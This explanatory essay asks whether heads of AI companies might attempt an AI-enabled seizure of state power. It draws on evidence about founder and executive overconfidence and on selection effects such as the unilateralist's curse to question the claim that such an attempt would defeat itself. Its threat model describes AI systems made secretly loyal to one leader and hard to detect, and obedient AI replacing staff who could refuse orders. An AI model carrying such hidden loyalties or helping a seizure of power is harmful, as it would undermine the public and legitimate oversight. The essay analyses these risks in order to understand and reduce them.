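# Founders' Overconfidence and the Expected Value of an Unprecedented Attempt to Seize Power

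## Why a leader's estimate of the odds matters

A handful of people lead the companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, and some researchers worry that one of them could someday use it to take over a country. One response is that no sensible leader would try, because the attempt would probably fail and the leader would then lose everything he or she already has. On this view, the public can count on AI executives to recognize that an attempt would be against their own interests.

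But a leader decides based on the odds they believe they have. People, including founders and chief executives, often overestimate their own chances. Someone who thinks an attempt would probably work has no reason to accept the first step of the argument, however poor the real odds are. How reassuring the argument is therefore depends on how leaders estimate their odds and how wrong those estimates are likely to be.

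### What a seizure attempt is

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of coups in which a very small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. They think the most likely culprits are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy. The AI they have in mind outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, and was far beyond anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. They also warn that whoever succeeded might stay in power indefinitely. Here, *seizure attempt* means an attempt by a few leaders of an AI company to use advanced AI to take lasting and illegitimate control of a state or the wider world.

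Forethought names three developments that would raise the risk. Institutions could replace their staff, who can refuse an order, with AI systems loyal to whoever is in charge. Someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group, and outsiders would struggle to detect this loyalty. And a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves.

In all of these, the plotters need fewer people to go along with them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own systems internally, draws the same contrast with traditional coups, which take many human conspirators. The idea also comes from inside the industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. AI companies come fourth, behind the Chinese Communist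 Party, democracies that compete in AI and undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He admits that this is awkward for someone in his job to write.

### The case that an attempt would defeat itself

There are decent reasons to think an attempt to seize power would fail. Amodei points out that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do would be illegal or at least "exceedingly suspicious". In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. She adds that those who now hold power, including voters and the media, will try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

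In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson also said that a head of state can take each step openly and claim a legitimate reason for it, while a company head would have to work in secret, and evidence could come to light years later. He suspects that for most of the period of fastest AI progress, a company considering a coup would conclude that it might get caught.

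A failed attempt to seize power would put at risk everything the leaders of these companies already have, including their liberty. They lawfully hold wealth and influence that hardly anyone in history has matched. Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath, in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, that there is "a certain randomness" to how a few people came to lead firms that may soon power much of the economy. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident".

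Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, came close to stating the whole self-defeat argument. He imagined the head of an AI company who is 95% confident that a secretly loyal AI has no hidden aims of its own. He said that such people seem to have comfortable lives, so a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe ought to look pretty bad to them. This version of the argument requires a leader to be very confident before going ahead, because it considers only one way the plan could go wrong and Filan thinks a 5% risk of that is already too high.

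Davidson was only partly persuaded. A company that releases a powerful system has already accepted some risk that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The company might put that risk at 5% or 0.5%, and Davidson did not see why training the system to be loyal to the boss would add much to it. Filan answered that a coup plan also involves giving the AI more reach than the company otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that he had not thought of. But he expects companies to spread their systems everywhere anyway, because they will not be very worried about misalignment. He agreed that they will hesitate to the extent that they do worry.

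Both men argue that the leader's own worry deters him. Filan's 95% is the leader's own estimate, and the same reasoning would have much less force if he were 99.9% sure of the same machine. Forethought suggests that leaders may only contemplate seizing power when they have a clear opportunity, and a leader who overrates his chances will think he has one sooner.

The self-defeat argument applies only to leaders who could be tempted to seize power if the odds were good enough. An estimate of the odds does not affect the decision of a leader who would refuse at any odds because the act is wrong.

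### Expected value, and whose probability goes into it

The argument relies on *expected value*, which is what a choice would bring on average if one could repeat it many times. One calculates it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a friend offers a runner a bet. He pays her $20 if she finishes ten kilometres in under fifty minutes on Sunday, and she pays him $10 if she does not. She has run the distance forty times this year and beaten fifty minutes in ten of those runs. At a chance of one in four, she would win $20 once and lose $10 three times in four such bets, an average loss of $2.50 a bet, so she should decline. But she feels fit and thinks she has an even chance. At those odds she would win two of the four bets and lose two, an average gain of $5 a bet. The bet breaks even at a chance of one in three, which is her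 *action threshold*. Her optimism raises her estimate above that threshold, so a losing bet looks worth taking.

Her 50% is a *subjective probability*, the chance of success as the person deciding sees it. The 25% is a *supported probability*, the chance that the available evidence warrants. The true chance may differ, for example if she has a cold coming on that nobody knows about yet. But nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, so the supported probability is the best available estimate.

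She reached her 50% by taking the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details of the case: the new shoes, the flat course, a good week of training. The *outside view* ignores those details and looks at how similar cases turned out, here the forty earlier runs. The outside view is not always the better guide. If all forty runs were over hills and Sunday's course is flat, her record understates her chances. But people usually give the details too much weight because they are more vivid than the record.

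The outside and inside views of a seizure attempt conflict sharply. The outside view starts from the near-absence of successful coups in mature democracies. The three developments that Forethought describes are inside-view reasons to think that record is a poor guide, since it comes from a world in which plotters needed thousands of people to cooperate. Those reasons may be sound, but they are also the sort that a leader with privileged knowledge of his own company's systems would find easy to believe.

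The runner's bet involves only $10, so it leaves out the effect of large stakes. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing a home matters more to them than gaining a second one. By the same reasoning, a leader with a lot to lose should want odds well above the level at which the bet breaks even in money. This strengthens the self-defeat argument for a leader who knows the odds, but it doesn't help with one who misjudges them.

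### Three errors under one name

So far, "overrating one's chances" has meant a single mistake. Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for several, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

*Overestimation* is believing one's performance or chance of success to be better than it is. A student who thinks she got five questions out of ten right, when she got three, has overestimated. *Overplacement* is believing that one compares better with others than one really does. A student who thinks she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. To test for it, researchers ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. These ranges should contain the answer 90% of the time, but in the experiments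 that Moore and Healy cite, they do so less than half the time.

Only overestimation directly raises a stated chance of success. A runner who overplaces herself might wrongly believe that she is the fastest in her club and still put her chance of beating fifty minutes on Sunday at one in four, which is what her forty runs support. Overprecision can push a forecast either way. If she expects to finish in 48 minutes, too narrow a margin of error makes success look more likely than it is, and if she expects 52, it makes success look less likely than it is.

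Both errors can still contribute to an overestimate. A seizure attempt is a contest, so a leader who overrates his company relative to the people who would resist it will probably overrate his chances as well. A leader who is too sure of a high estimate will be slow to lower it.

Yes-or-no questions, such as whether an attempt to seize power will succeed, blur the distinction between overestimating one's performance and overstating the precision of one's knowledge. In one well-known experiment, participants chose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then gave the probability that they were right. Their confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy, but a person who is too sure of such an answer makes both errors at once, and experimenters can't separate them. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation used this kind of design, so much of the published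 evidence doesn't isolate overestimation. The distinction matters little for a leader's decision. If a leader puts the chance of success at 90% when the evidence supports 10%, either error makes the expected value of the attempt too high.

Moore and Healy also found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate how well they did and yet think they did worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reverse. They argue that limited information can produce these errors without vanity. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and she scores two. She has only a rough sense of how it went, so her estimate falls between her prior guess and the truth, perhaps at three or four, which is too high. She knows even less about how the other students did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, and she concludes that they beat her. In an experiment by other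 researchers, participants gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

Taking over a state is a hard task. The theory is about people judging their quiz scores after taking the quiz, so it applies only loosely to a leader who is still considering an attempt. But it suggests that he could sincerely doubt he is better placed than his rivals and still estimate his own chance of success at several times its true value.

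### A forecast that nobody can score

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, such as the student's actual score or the length of the Nile, and could compare people's beliefs with it. When a single forecast can't be checked this way, a long run of forecasts can be checked for *calibration*. Of all the things that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning finds out within a year or two whether it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and she can correct her estimates as results keep coming in.

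A leader considering an attempt to seize power has no earlier attempts to learn from, either his own or those of anyone else in his position with comparable technology. If he went ahead, he would learn very little from the result about whether his estimate was right, since an attempt could succeed or fail whether its chance of success was 5% or 60%. Any lesson would also come too late to help him, because a failed attempt would leave him in no position to try again.

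So "overconfident" here has to mean *more confident than the evidence supports*, because we can't use its ordinary meaning, that someone's confidence exceeds how well they do. A man who is certain his one lottery ticket will win is overconfident even if it does. Likewise, a leader whose attempt to seize power succeeded might have been overconfident, and a failed attempt would not prove that the leader had misjudged the odds.

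A weakness of this definition is that people can disagree about what the evidence supports. Careful people could reach a very low estimate if they give most weight to the history of coups, or a higher one if they give most weight to what advanced AI might do. It is therefore better to treat the supported probability as a range, and to say that a leader overestimates the odds only if their estimate is above the whole range. Justifying a very high estimate would require strong evidence, gathered beforehand, that the technical side of the plan would work. On AXRP, Davidson said that this might be very hard to predict.

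## What founders and executives predict, and what happens

Researchers can check many business forecasts within months, which they can't do with forecasts about seizing power. They have asked founders and executives to predict their firms' survival, sales and hiring, and the better studies compared those predictions with what happened. Most of the people surveyed run small shops and service firms, so applying the results to the head of an AI company requires some care. The results are still the best available measurements of how far people misjudge their own ventures.

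### The 1988 survey of new owners

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) was the first systematic study of how founders rate their own chances of success. It surveyed 2,994 people in the United States who had become business owners in 1984 or 1985, nearly two-thirds of them by starting a firm and most of the rest by buying one. Almost half were in retail. They had a lot at stake, since half had put in $20,000 or more and the typical owner worked at least 60 hours a week.

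Owners answered the question "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and their average answer was 8.1. Of these owners, 81% chose 7 or higher, and 33% chose 10, meaning certain success. Their average answer for "any business like yours" was 5.9. Comparing their own chances with those of similar firms, 68% of owners thought theirs were better and 5% thought they were worse.

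Cooper and colleagues compared these answers with earlier studies of business survival, in which between 50% and 71% of firms had closed or changed hands after five years. If success means lasting five years under the same owner, the founders' 5.9 for similar firms was slightly too high, and the 8.1 for their own was far too high. In Moore and Healy's terms, the gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is a sign of overplacement, and the gap between 8.1 and the survival record is a sign of overestimation.

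The owners' confidence also had almost nothing to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues examined nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including starting capital, a college education and previous business ownership. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves. People who had been in business for 16 months or more were as optimistic as people who had just opened.

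The size of the owners' error is hard to measure, partly because the question did not define success. An owner who took it to mean still making a living from the business next year could reasonably answer 9. The survival studies also group businesses that were sold with those that closed, so an owner who sold the shop at a good profit would count as a failure.

The timing of the survey is also a problem, because the median owner had already been in business for twelve months. People tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, which psychologists call *post-decisional bolstering*, and Cooper and colleagues thought this might explain much of the owners' optimism. The owners may have given themselves lower odds while they were still deciding. A leader's decision to attempt to seize power depends on his estimate before he commits himself.

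In their 1988 article, Cooper and colleagues compared the odds the owners gave with what happened to other people's firms. They planned to follow the owners for two more years but did not yet know which of the owners' businesses would survive.

Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen (2014), in *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival*, compared founders' forecasts with what happened to their firms. They studied people starting businesses in the United States and new firms in Finland, and in both countries the founders were too optimistic on average. The forecasts also barely distinguished the firms that survived from those that closed.

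Forecasters call this second fault poor *resolution*, as distinct from poor calibration. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Hyytinen and colleagues point out that telling founders how often similar firms survive could improve their calibration but probably not their resolution. About a quarter of the founders gave no estimate of a typical venture's survival rate, the simplest form of the outside view.

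### Sales forecasts with money riding on them

Forecasts of sales are easier to check than forecasts of "success". For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) worked with a large US payments company that had exact records of how much money its customers took. Between 2019 and 2024 they collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 firms. The typical firm had two employees, and the person answering was nearly always its founder. Each owner predicted how much the firm would take through the payments company over the next three months. Owners usually won $25 if their forecast came within 10% of the actual figure, and in some rounds they could win up to $400.

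Only 18% of the forecasts came that close. Owners who received no help from the researchers would have forecast slightly more accurately if they had repeated their sales from the previous quarter.

On average the forecasts were about 16% too high, roughly the error of an owner who predicts $118,000 and takes in $100,000. The average forecast was too high in all ten rounds of the survey, by anywhere from 4% in late 2022 to 35% in early 2019. The rounds covered a stable expansion, the pandemic recession and the recovery, so bad luck in one year can't explain the result.

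But not all owners were optimists. About as many forecasts were too low as too high, so the median error was about zero, but the average was positive because the overestimates were larger. Bloom and colleagues looked separately at 457 firms that had answered at least eight times. About a tenth of these firms forecast too high by an average of 51% or more, and another tenth forecast too low by an average of 37% or more. Owners who erred in one direction tended to do so again, and their errors still helped to predict new ones two years later. So we can infer fairly little about someone's bias from the fact that they are a founder, and could infer a good deal more from a record of their past forecasts.

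The owners were also too sure of their forecasts. In later rounds they gave a lowest and a highest figure for their sales, along with the probability of each. Actual sales fell outside that range 39% of the time. The owners' answers implied about half the true variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around the average.

In 2022 Bloom and colleagues asked the owners in the survey how likely they were to win the reward. The average answer was 63%, more than three times the rate at which they won. This question comes closest to what a leader would have to estimate, because the owners gave their chance of success at a clearly defined task.

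Still, the gap between 63% and 18% mixes overestimation with overprecision, as answers to most yes-or-no questions do. Outsiders also misjudged the task. Bloom and colleagues asked 53 people, mostly economists and economics students, to guess how often the owners won, and the average guess was 47%. These outsiders had no reason to flatter the owners, but they underrated how hard it is to predict a small firm's sales. The owners probably made the same mistake and were also optimistic about themselves.

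### Four attempts to improve the forecasts

Bloom and colleagues ran four randomized trials to find out why the forecasts were so poor. In the first, they asked half the owners to look up their last three months of revenue on their account page before making a forecast. In the second, they varied the reward for accuracy from nothing to $400. In the third, owners practiced forecasting sales for up to ten made-up businesses and saw a suggested answer after each. In the fourth, owners had to list possible outcomes from lowest to highest before giving their main forecast.

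| Trial | Average optimism | Share of forecasts within 10% | Change in that share that economists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up recent sales | Down 3.7 points | Up 2.0 points | Up 7.8 points |
| Larger rewards | Down 1.9 points per $100 | Up 0.9 points per $100 | Up 5.7 points for $400 |
| Practice on made-up businesses | No clear change | No clear change | Up 10.9 points |
| Setting out a range of outcomes first | No clear change | No clear change | Up 9.3 points |

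Looking up the sales figures added about 45 seconds to the survey and reduced average optimism by around a third. It also made the owners' ranges a little more realistic. But the benefit was gone by the next round, because owners who had looked up the figures once when the researchers asked did not keep doing it. Bloom and colleagues estimate that looking was worth perhaps $500 an hour in extra rewards. They think owners didn't do it because they believed they already knew enough.

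Larger rewards made owners spend more time on the forecast, from 50 seconds when they could win nothing to about 110 seconds when they could win $300 or more. Above $200, the average optimism almost disappeared, but the forecasts became only slightly more accurate. The money lowered all the forecasts by a similar amount, including those that were already too low, and it had no effect on overprecision. The improvement did not last into the next round.

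Over the ten practice exercises, the owners' errors in judging other people's businesses fell by roughly half. They then forecast their own sales as badly as before, so apparently none of the improvement carried over to their own businesses.

The rewards trial gives the self-defeat argument only limited support, because it doesn't show that the prospect of prison would make the head of an AI company less optimistic. The trial removed most of the owners' optimism by offering them a few hundred dollars for accuracy. They already had plenty at stake in how their businesses did, as Cooper's owners had with their savings and their 60-hour weeks, and this had not made either group realistic. A leader who risks prison does have a strong reason to estimate his chances accurately before he acts. But if he responded as the owners in the trial did, he would lower his estimate without making it much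 more reliable.

### Plans to hire

Founders might overestimate the chance that their business gets going, or how large it will become if it does. In *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, Dinlersoz and Ma (2026) separated these two errors by linking 17 million US business applications, in which applicants state their hiring plans, to records of what followed. On average, applicants expected to employ more people than they did, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. Those who expected to become employers and succeeded typically underestimated how many people they would employ in the first year.

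A group can overestimate on average even when its successful members underestimate. Suppose ten applicants each expect to employ four people. Six never hire anyone, and the other four employ five people each. The group expected 40 jobs and created 20, even though everyone who hired anyone had guessed too low.

The Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, reported in *Fewer New Businesses Have Become Employers* (2020) that 34.9% of US business applications in 2005 gave a planned date for paying the first wages, and 21.1% led to a firm that hired someone within two years. Even if every firm that hired had planned to, roughly two in five applicants who planned to hire did not do so in that time. By 2019 the figures were 13.6% and a projected 11.0%, which implies a shortfall of roughly one in five. The real shortfalls were probably larger, since some of the firms that hired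 had not planned to.

The applicants seem to have overestimated their chance of success and, if anything, underestimated what success would bring. If AI leaders made the same mistake, they would overestimate their probability of success, which is the number the self-defeat argument depends on.

This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. First, the applicants who became employers are the ones for whom things went well, so it is not very surprising that they beat their own forecasts. Second, filing an application commits a person to very little, and some applicants who never hired had probably looked harder at the idea and sensibly dropped it, rather than tried and failed. That is mildly reassuring, because it means some inflated hopes disappear before anyone has committed much to them.

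### Executives of large companies

Large firms are more likely than small ones to have professional sales forecasters. In a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey cited by Bloom and colleagues, 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had them, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten. *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) cites an earlier study by Jose Maria Barrero that found no average overestimation among large firms. Among the payments company's customers, however, larger firms made more accurate forecasts but were no less optimistic. The evidence on whether larger firms are less optimistic is therefore mixed, and few of those customers were large compared with listed companies.

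Founders may stay unusually optimistic even after their companies have grown large. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed firms. They used four measures:

- the tone of the chief executive's posts on Twitter
- the tone of his or her remarks on earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors
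- whether the company's earnings forecasts turned out too high
- when the chief executive exercised stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price

The last measure works because an executive who thinks the shares are undervalued has a reason to keep options he could already cash in at a profit. On all four measures, the founders looked more overconfident than the hired executives. Lee and colleagues also found that investors seemed unaware of the difference. Their result compares the two groups, so it doesn't measure how far either group's beliefs are from the truth. Of the four measures, only the earnings forecasts compare a prediction directly with an outcome.

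Chief financial officers have a much longer record of forecasts. Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask senior finance executives to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next year, and to give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing it. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, covers more than 13,300 of these forecasts, and the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, extends the record to surveys up to 2017. The ranges contained the actual return 24.0% of the time in the newer surveys and 31.5% over the whole period.

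These executives' average forecast for the market's return was 5.0%, which matched the actual average, so they were not overly optimistic. But their ranges were far too narrow, averaging about 14 percentage points wide, when ranges based on the market's history since 1950 would have been about 41 points wide.

The width of the ranges is better evidence of overconfidence than the low success rates, because a 14-point range was too narrow whether or not a crash occurred. The thousands of forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, since all the executives in a given quarter were predicting the same number and a single crash could make them all miss at once. In early 2008, none of 280 executives gave a range that included the fall that followed.

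Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms. Overprecision can push a forecast either way, so these executives did not necessarily think too highly of their firms.

### Whether they believe what they say

A founder who tells investors that the company can't fail may not believe it, since optimism helps to raise money and keep staff. If founders are exaggerating, their public predictions are weaker evidence about an attempt to seize power, because a leader would decide using his private estimate, which could be sound.

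The objection is strong against the measures based on Twitter posts, earnings calls and earnings forecasts. Chief executives post and speak on calls partly to impress investors, and companies publish their forecasts for the same audience. The objection is weaker against the stock options, where the executive's own money is at risk, and weaker still against the hiring plans, since a business application does little to win over investors. It is also weak against the forecasts from the payments company's customers, who gave them to researchers and were paid for accuracy.

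The rewards trial comes closest to directly testing whether owners believe their own forecasts. If they privately held a realistic forecast and inflated it out of habit, a large enough reward for accuracy should bring out the private one, and average optimism nearly vanished when rewards exceeded $200. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners keep up hopeful beliefs to motivate themselves, their employees and their investors, and can set those beliefs aside when accuracy pays. They also warn that surveys without such rewards, including some of their own earlier work, may have overstated how optimistic people are. Cooper's owners had no reward for accuracy either, so their 8.1 may be partly exaggeration.

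But salesmanship does not explain the rest of the error. Owners who secretly knew the truth would have won much more often when the reward was large, but even $400 raised the success rate only to about one in five. They would also have easily given realistic ranges. And owners who knew the limits of their own judgement would have looked up their sales figures when doing so could earn them money.

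There may also be no clear difference between promoting a belief and holding it. Bloom and colleagues mention Apple co-founder Steve Jobs as a famous example of someone who maintained overly optimistic beliefs to motivate employees and investors. Such a leader might never have formed a separate, realistic estimate.

### Experience and learning

Some researchers find smaller errors among people who know their field. In *Industry and startup experience on entrepreneur forecast performance in new firms* (2014), Cassar studied 2,304 founders and found that those with experience in their industry made more accurate and less biased forecasts, especially in high-technology industries. Hyytinen and his co-authors studied American and Finnish founders in *Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (2012) and found that those with more education and industry experience were less optimistic, and that a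 small subset of founders had no bias. They also note that not every study finds overoptimism. Lowe and Ziedonis, for instance, could not link it to attempts to commercialize inventions from US universities.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Cooper's, where preparation made almost no difference. The newer work deserves more weight on this point because it compares founders' forecasts with what later happened to their firms. Cassar's explanation is that knowledge of the setting helps founders judge their prospects. The head of an AI company knows a great deal about AI, which could make his forecasts about the technology better than most people's, but he has no comparable experience of overthrowing a government.

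Time in business seems to improve owners' forecasts less than knowledge of the industry does. Yang and colleagues followed about 1,000 small firms in Utah for 13 months and found that owners overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, an error that would compound to about 80% over a year. Among firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was still 4%. This may be partly because owners forget their mistakes. When the researchers asked them how large their past errors had been, the median answer was zero.

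The researchers reminded one group of owners of their errors every month. These owners stayed as overconfident as the rest, and the most overconfident among them now tended to blame outside events for the errors. Another group developed hypotheses about what drove their results and tested them, and the owners who put real effort into the testing became less optimistic. These preliminary results suggest that facts alone are easy to explain away, but they don't show whether an adviser could make a founder less optimistic, as the testing did.

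Finance executives also learned slowly. After an outcome fell outside their predicted range, they widened the next range by only about 2 percentage points, though they needed to widen it by nearly 30. Boutros and colleagues found that executives learned less from each further miss, and by the ninth they did not widen the range at all. Those whose first ranges were the most unrealistic adjusted the least. If AI leaders are similar, those with the most inflated estimates will be the slowest to lower them.

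### Applying the figures to a seizure attempt

Researchers have measured errors in predictions of sales, survival, hiring and stock returns. None of these studies measured anyone's odds of winning a contest for power, and their figures do not convert into such odds. The 16% in the payments study is an error in an amount of money, so adding 16 points to a leader's chance of success would make no sense.

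The owners' 63% and 18% look more usable because both are chances, but their ratio of 3.5 belongs to one task and depends heavily on how difficult that task is. If the owners had won whenever they came within 50% of their actual sales, many more of them would have succeeded, and the ratio would have been much smaller. If half of them had won, it couldn't have been above two, because nobody can be more than 100% sure. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a leader with a supported probability of 5% would believe in something like 17%.

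A forecast about seizing power also differs from a business forecast because the leader would have to predict how well the people organizing to stop him would do. A shop's customers may stay away, but they don't organize to make the owner's forecast fail. Experiments on market entry come somewhat closer to the leader's situation, because a player's success depends on outdoing the others who choose to enter.

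## Why those who act tend to be those who overestimate

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had groups of 12 to 16 people play a game in which each player decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter a market with room for between two and eight of them. Players who stayed out gained and lost nothing. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, split $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more people entered than the market could hold, the entrants as a group made nothing, because the five $10 losses cancelled the $50.

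Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others. More people entered when skill mattered. According to *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2013), players expected to make money and expected the other entrants to lose it.

The excess was largest when Camerer and Lovallo had told people during recruitment that being good at trivia would help them earn more. These recruits apparently forgot that the others in the room had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake that Camerer and Lovallo called *reference group neglect*. A leader considering an attempt to seize power could easily make the same mistake. He has beaten many business rivals, but the people who run governments and security services also won contests to get their positions.

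A later experiment by Cain and colleagues complicates the picture. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then had each person choose one to compete on. One quiz carried a prize of $90 and the other $45, and players' chances of winning depended on their rank among those who chose the same quiz. The easy quiz attracted 107 of the 160, almost regardless of which prize it carried. This was usually a bad choice, because crowding reduced the average value of competing there to $2.52, compared with $5.09 on the hard quiz. Players chose the easy quiz even though they expected it to be more crowded.

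They chose it because they thought they compared well with others on the easy quiz. On the hard quiz they overestimated their own scores, guessing 4.6 out of 10 on average when they had got 3.6, but still thought they compared worse with others than they really did. Moore and Healy's theory predicts this pattern.

Taking over a state is also a hard contest, so the typical leader would probably stay out, which is mostly reassuring. But a seizure attempt needs only one entrant, and Cain and colleagues expected hard contests to attract the minority who believe, sometimes correctly, that they are better than the rest. Those who chose the hard quiz also benefited because few others did, but a state would resist just as strongly even if few people challenged it. If advanced AI made the task look easy to whoever controlled the AI, the result for the easy quiz would be more relevant.

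### Five leaders and one venture

Camerer and Lovallo's players entered the market too often because they overestimated their own skill. But even if a group's estimates are right on average, those who act will tend to be the ones who guessed too high, because people with low estimates don't try.

Suppose the leaders of five companies separately consider the same risky venture, and the evidence supports a 10% chance of success. Each makes some error in estimating that chance, but none leans towards optimism or pessimism. Each will go ahead if his estimate is above 25%.

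Statisticians often measure errors in probabilities on a scale called *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −2.2 in this case. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and no error on this scale can produce a probability below zero or above 100%. If the true chance is 10% and each leader's log-odds are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of their estimates will fall between 4% and 23%.

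An estimate of 25% has log-odds of −1.1, which is 1.1 standard deviations above the supported figure. Each leader has about a 14% chance of guessing at least that high. The chance that all five stay below 25% is 0.864⁵, or 48%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 52%. The highest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, which corresponds to a probability of 26%. A leader who goes ahead will typically believe his chance of success is about 36%.

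Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, because whether it happens then depends on the most favourable judgement in the group, not the average one. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, had some imported in 1859.

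Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants what is best for all, and that the step has the same value whoever takes it. Neither assumption holds for a seizure attempt, where each leader would want himself in charge. But the arithmetic of the example requires only that several people are able to act and that their errors in estimating the chance of success are independent. The five leaders would not face the same odds, however, since one company may have much better systems than the others. Some leaders would also refuse at any odds, which reduces the number of estimates that matter.

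The result also depends heavily on the size of the errors. If the supported probability were 1%, the chance that at least one of the five would estimate it above 25% would be about 0.1%. Doubling the standard deviation of their errors to 2 raises that chance to nearly 20%. Since a leader has no earlier attempts to learn from, the larger standard deviation may be more realistic.

### Choosing among plans

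The same selection happens when one person compares several options. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler show that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If the options are equally good and the errors independent, the best-looking of three will on average seem 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of ten 1.54. On this basis, a leader who considered ten plans, each with a 10% chance of success, would estimate his favourite's chance at about 34%.

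Ten plans for using the same AI system would not have independent errors, though. Smith and Winkler give the example of a research project whose possible strategies all rely on one estimate of whether the technology will work. An error in that estimate raises or lowers the estimated value of every strategy together, so choosing among them adds less to the overestimate. The effect is also smaller when one option really is better than the rest. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

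In that case the decision maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the decisions may be perfectly good and only the estimates of their results too high. That is reassuring for a manager who must choose one of several projects, but not for a leader who can also do nothing. The leader compares the best plan's inflated odds with his action threshold, and the true odds may be far below that threshold even if the plan really is the best of ten.

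*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen 2004) applies similar reasoning to people who start with different beliefs. Someone who tries to choose the action most likely to succeed is more likely to choose one whose chances he overestimates than one whose chances he underestimates. Van den Steen argues that this also leads people to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside factors. A man who picked a plan because he thought it excellent will reasonably suspect bad luck when it fails. The owners in Utah who blamed outside events for their forecasting errors may have been reasoning this way rather than protecting their pride.

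People who act may not be generally misguided. Chwolka and Raith, who want to debunk "the myth of the overconfident entrepreneur", show formally that overconfidence can make entry more likely without being a characteristic feature of those who enter. The mix of opportunities matters, as a variation on the five-leader example shows. Suppose half of all ventures have a supported probability of 40% and half have 10%, and leaders judge them with the same errors as before. Leaders go ahead with 76% of the better ventures and 14% of the worse ones, so about 85% of those who go ahead are right to do so, because their ventures clear the 25% threshold. Even these leaders overestimate somewhat on average, because those who guessed low stayed out.

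If only one venture in a hundred were good, about 95% of those that went ahead would be mistakes. Coups in mature democracies seem close to this case, given how rarely they happen, so a leader who thinks he has found a good opportunity should suspect an error.

### Shared information and shared bias

The leaders of AI companies read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so they would not judge an attempt independently. The table below shows how this changes the example, which still has a supported probability of 10% and a threshold of 25%.

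| Source of the leaders' errors | Chance that a given leader goes ahead | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 14% | 52% |
| Half the variance comes from shared evidence | 14% | 37% |
| The same evidence for all | 14% | 14% |
| Separate evidence, plus a shared bias that doubles everyone's odds | 34% | 88% |

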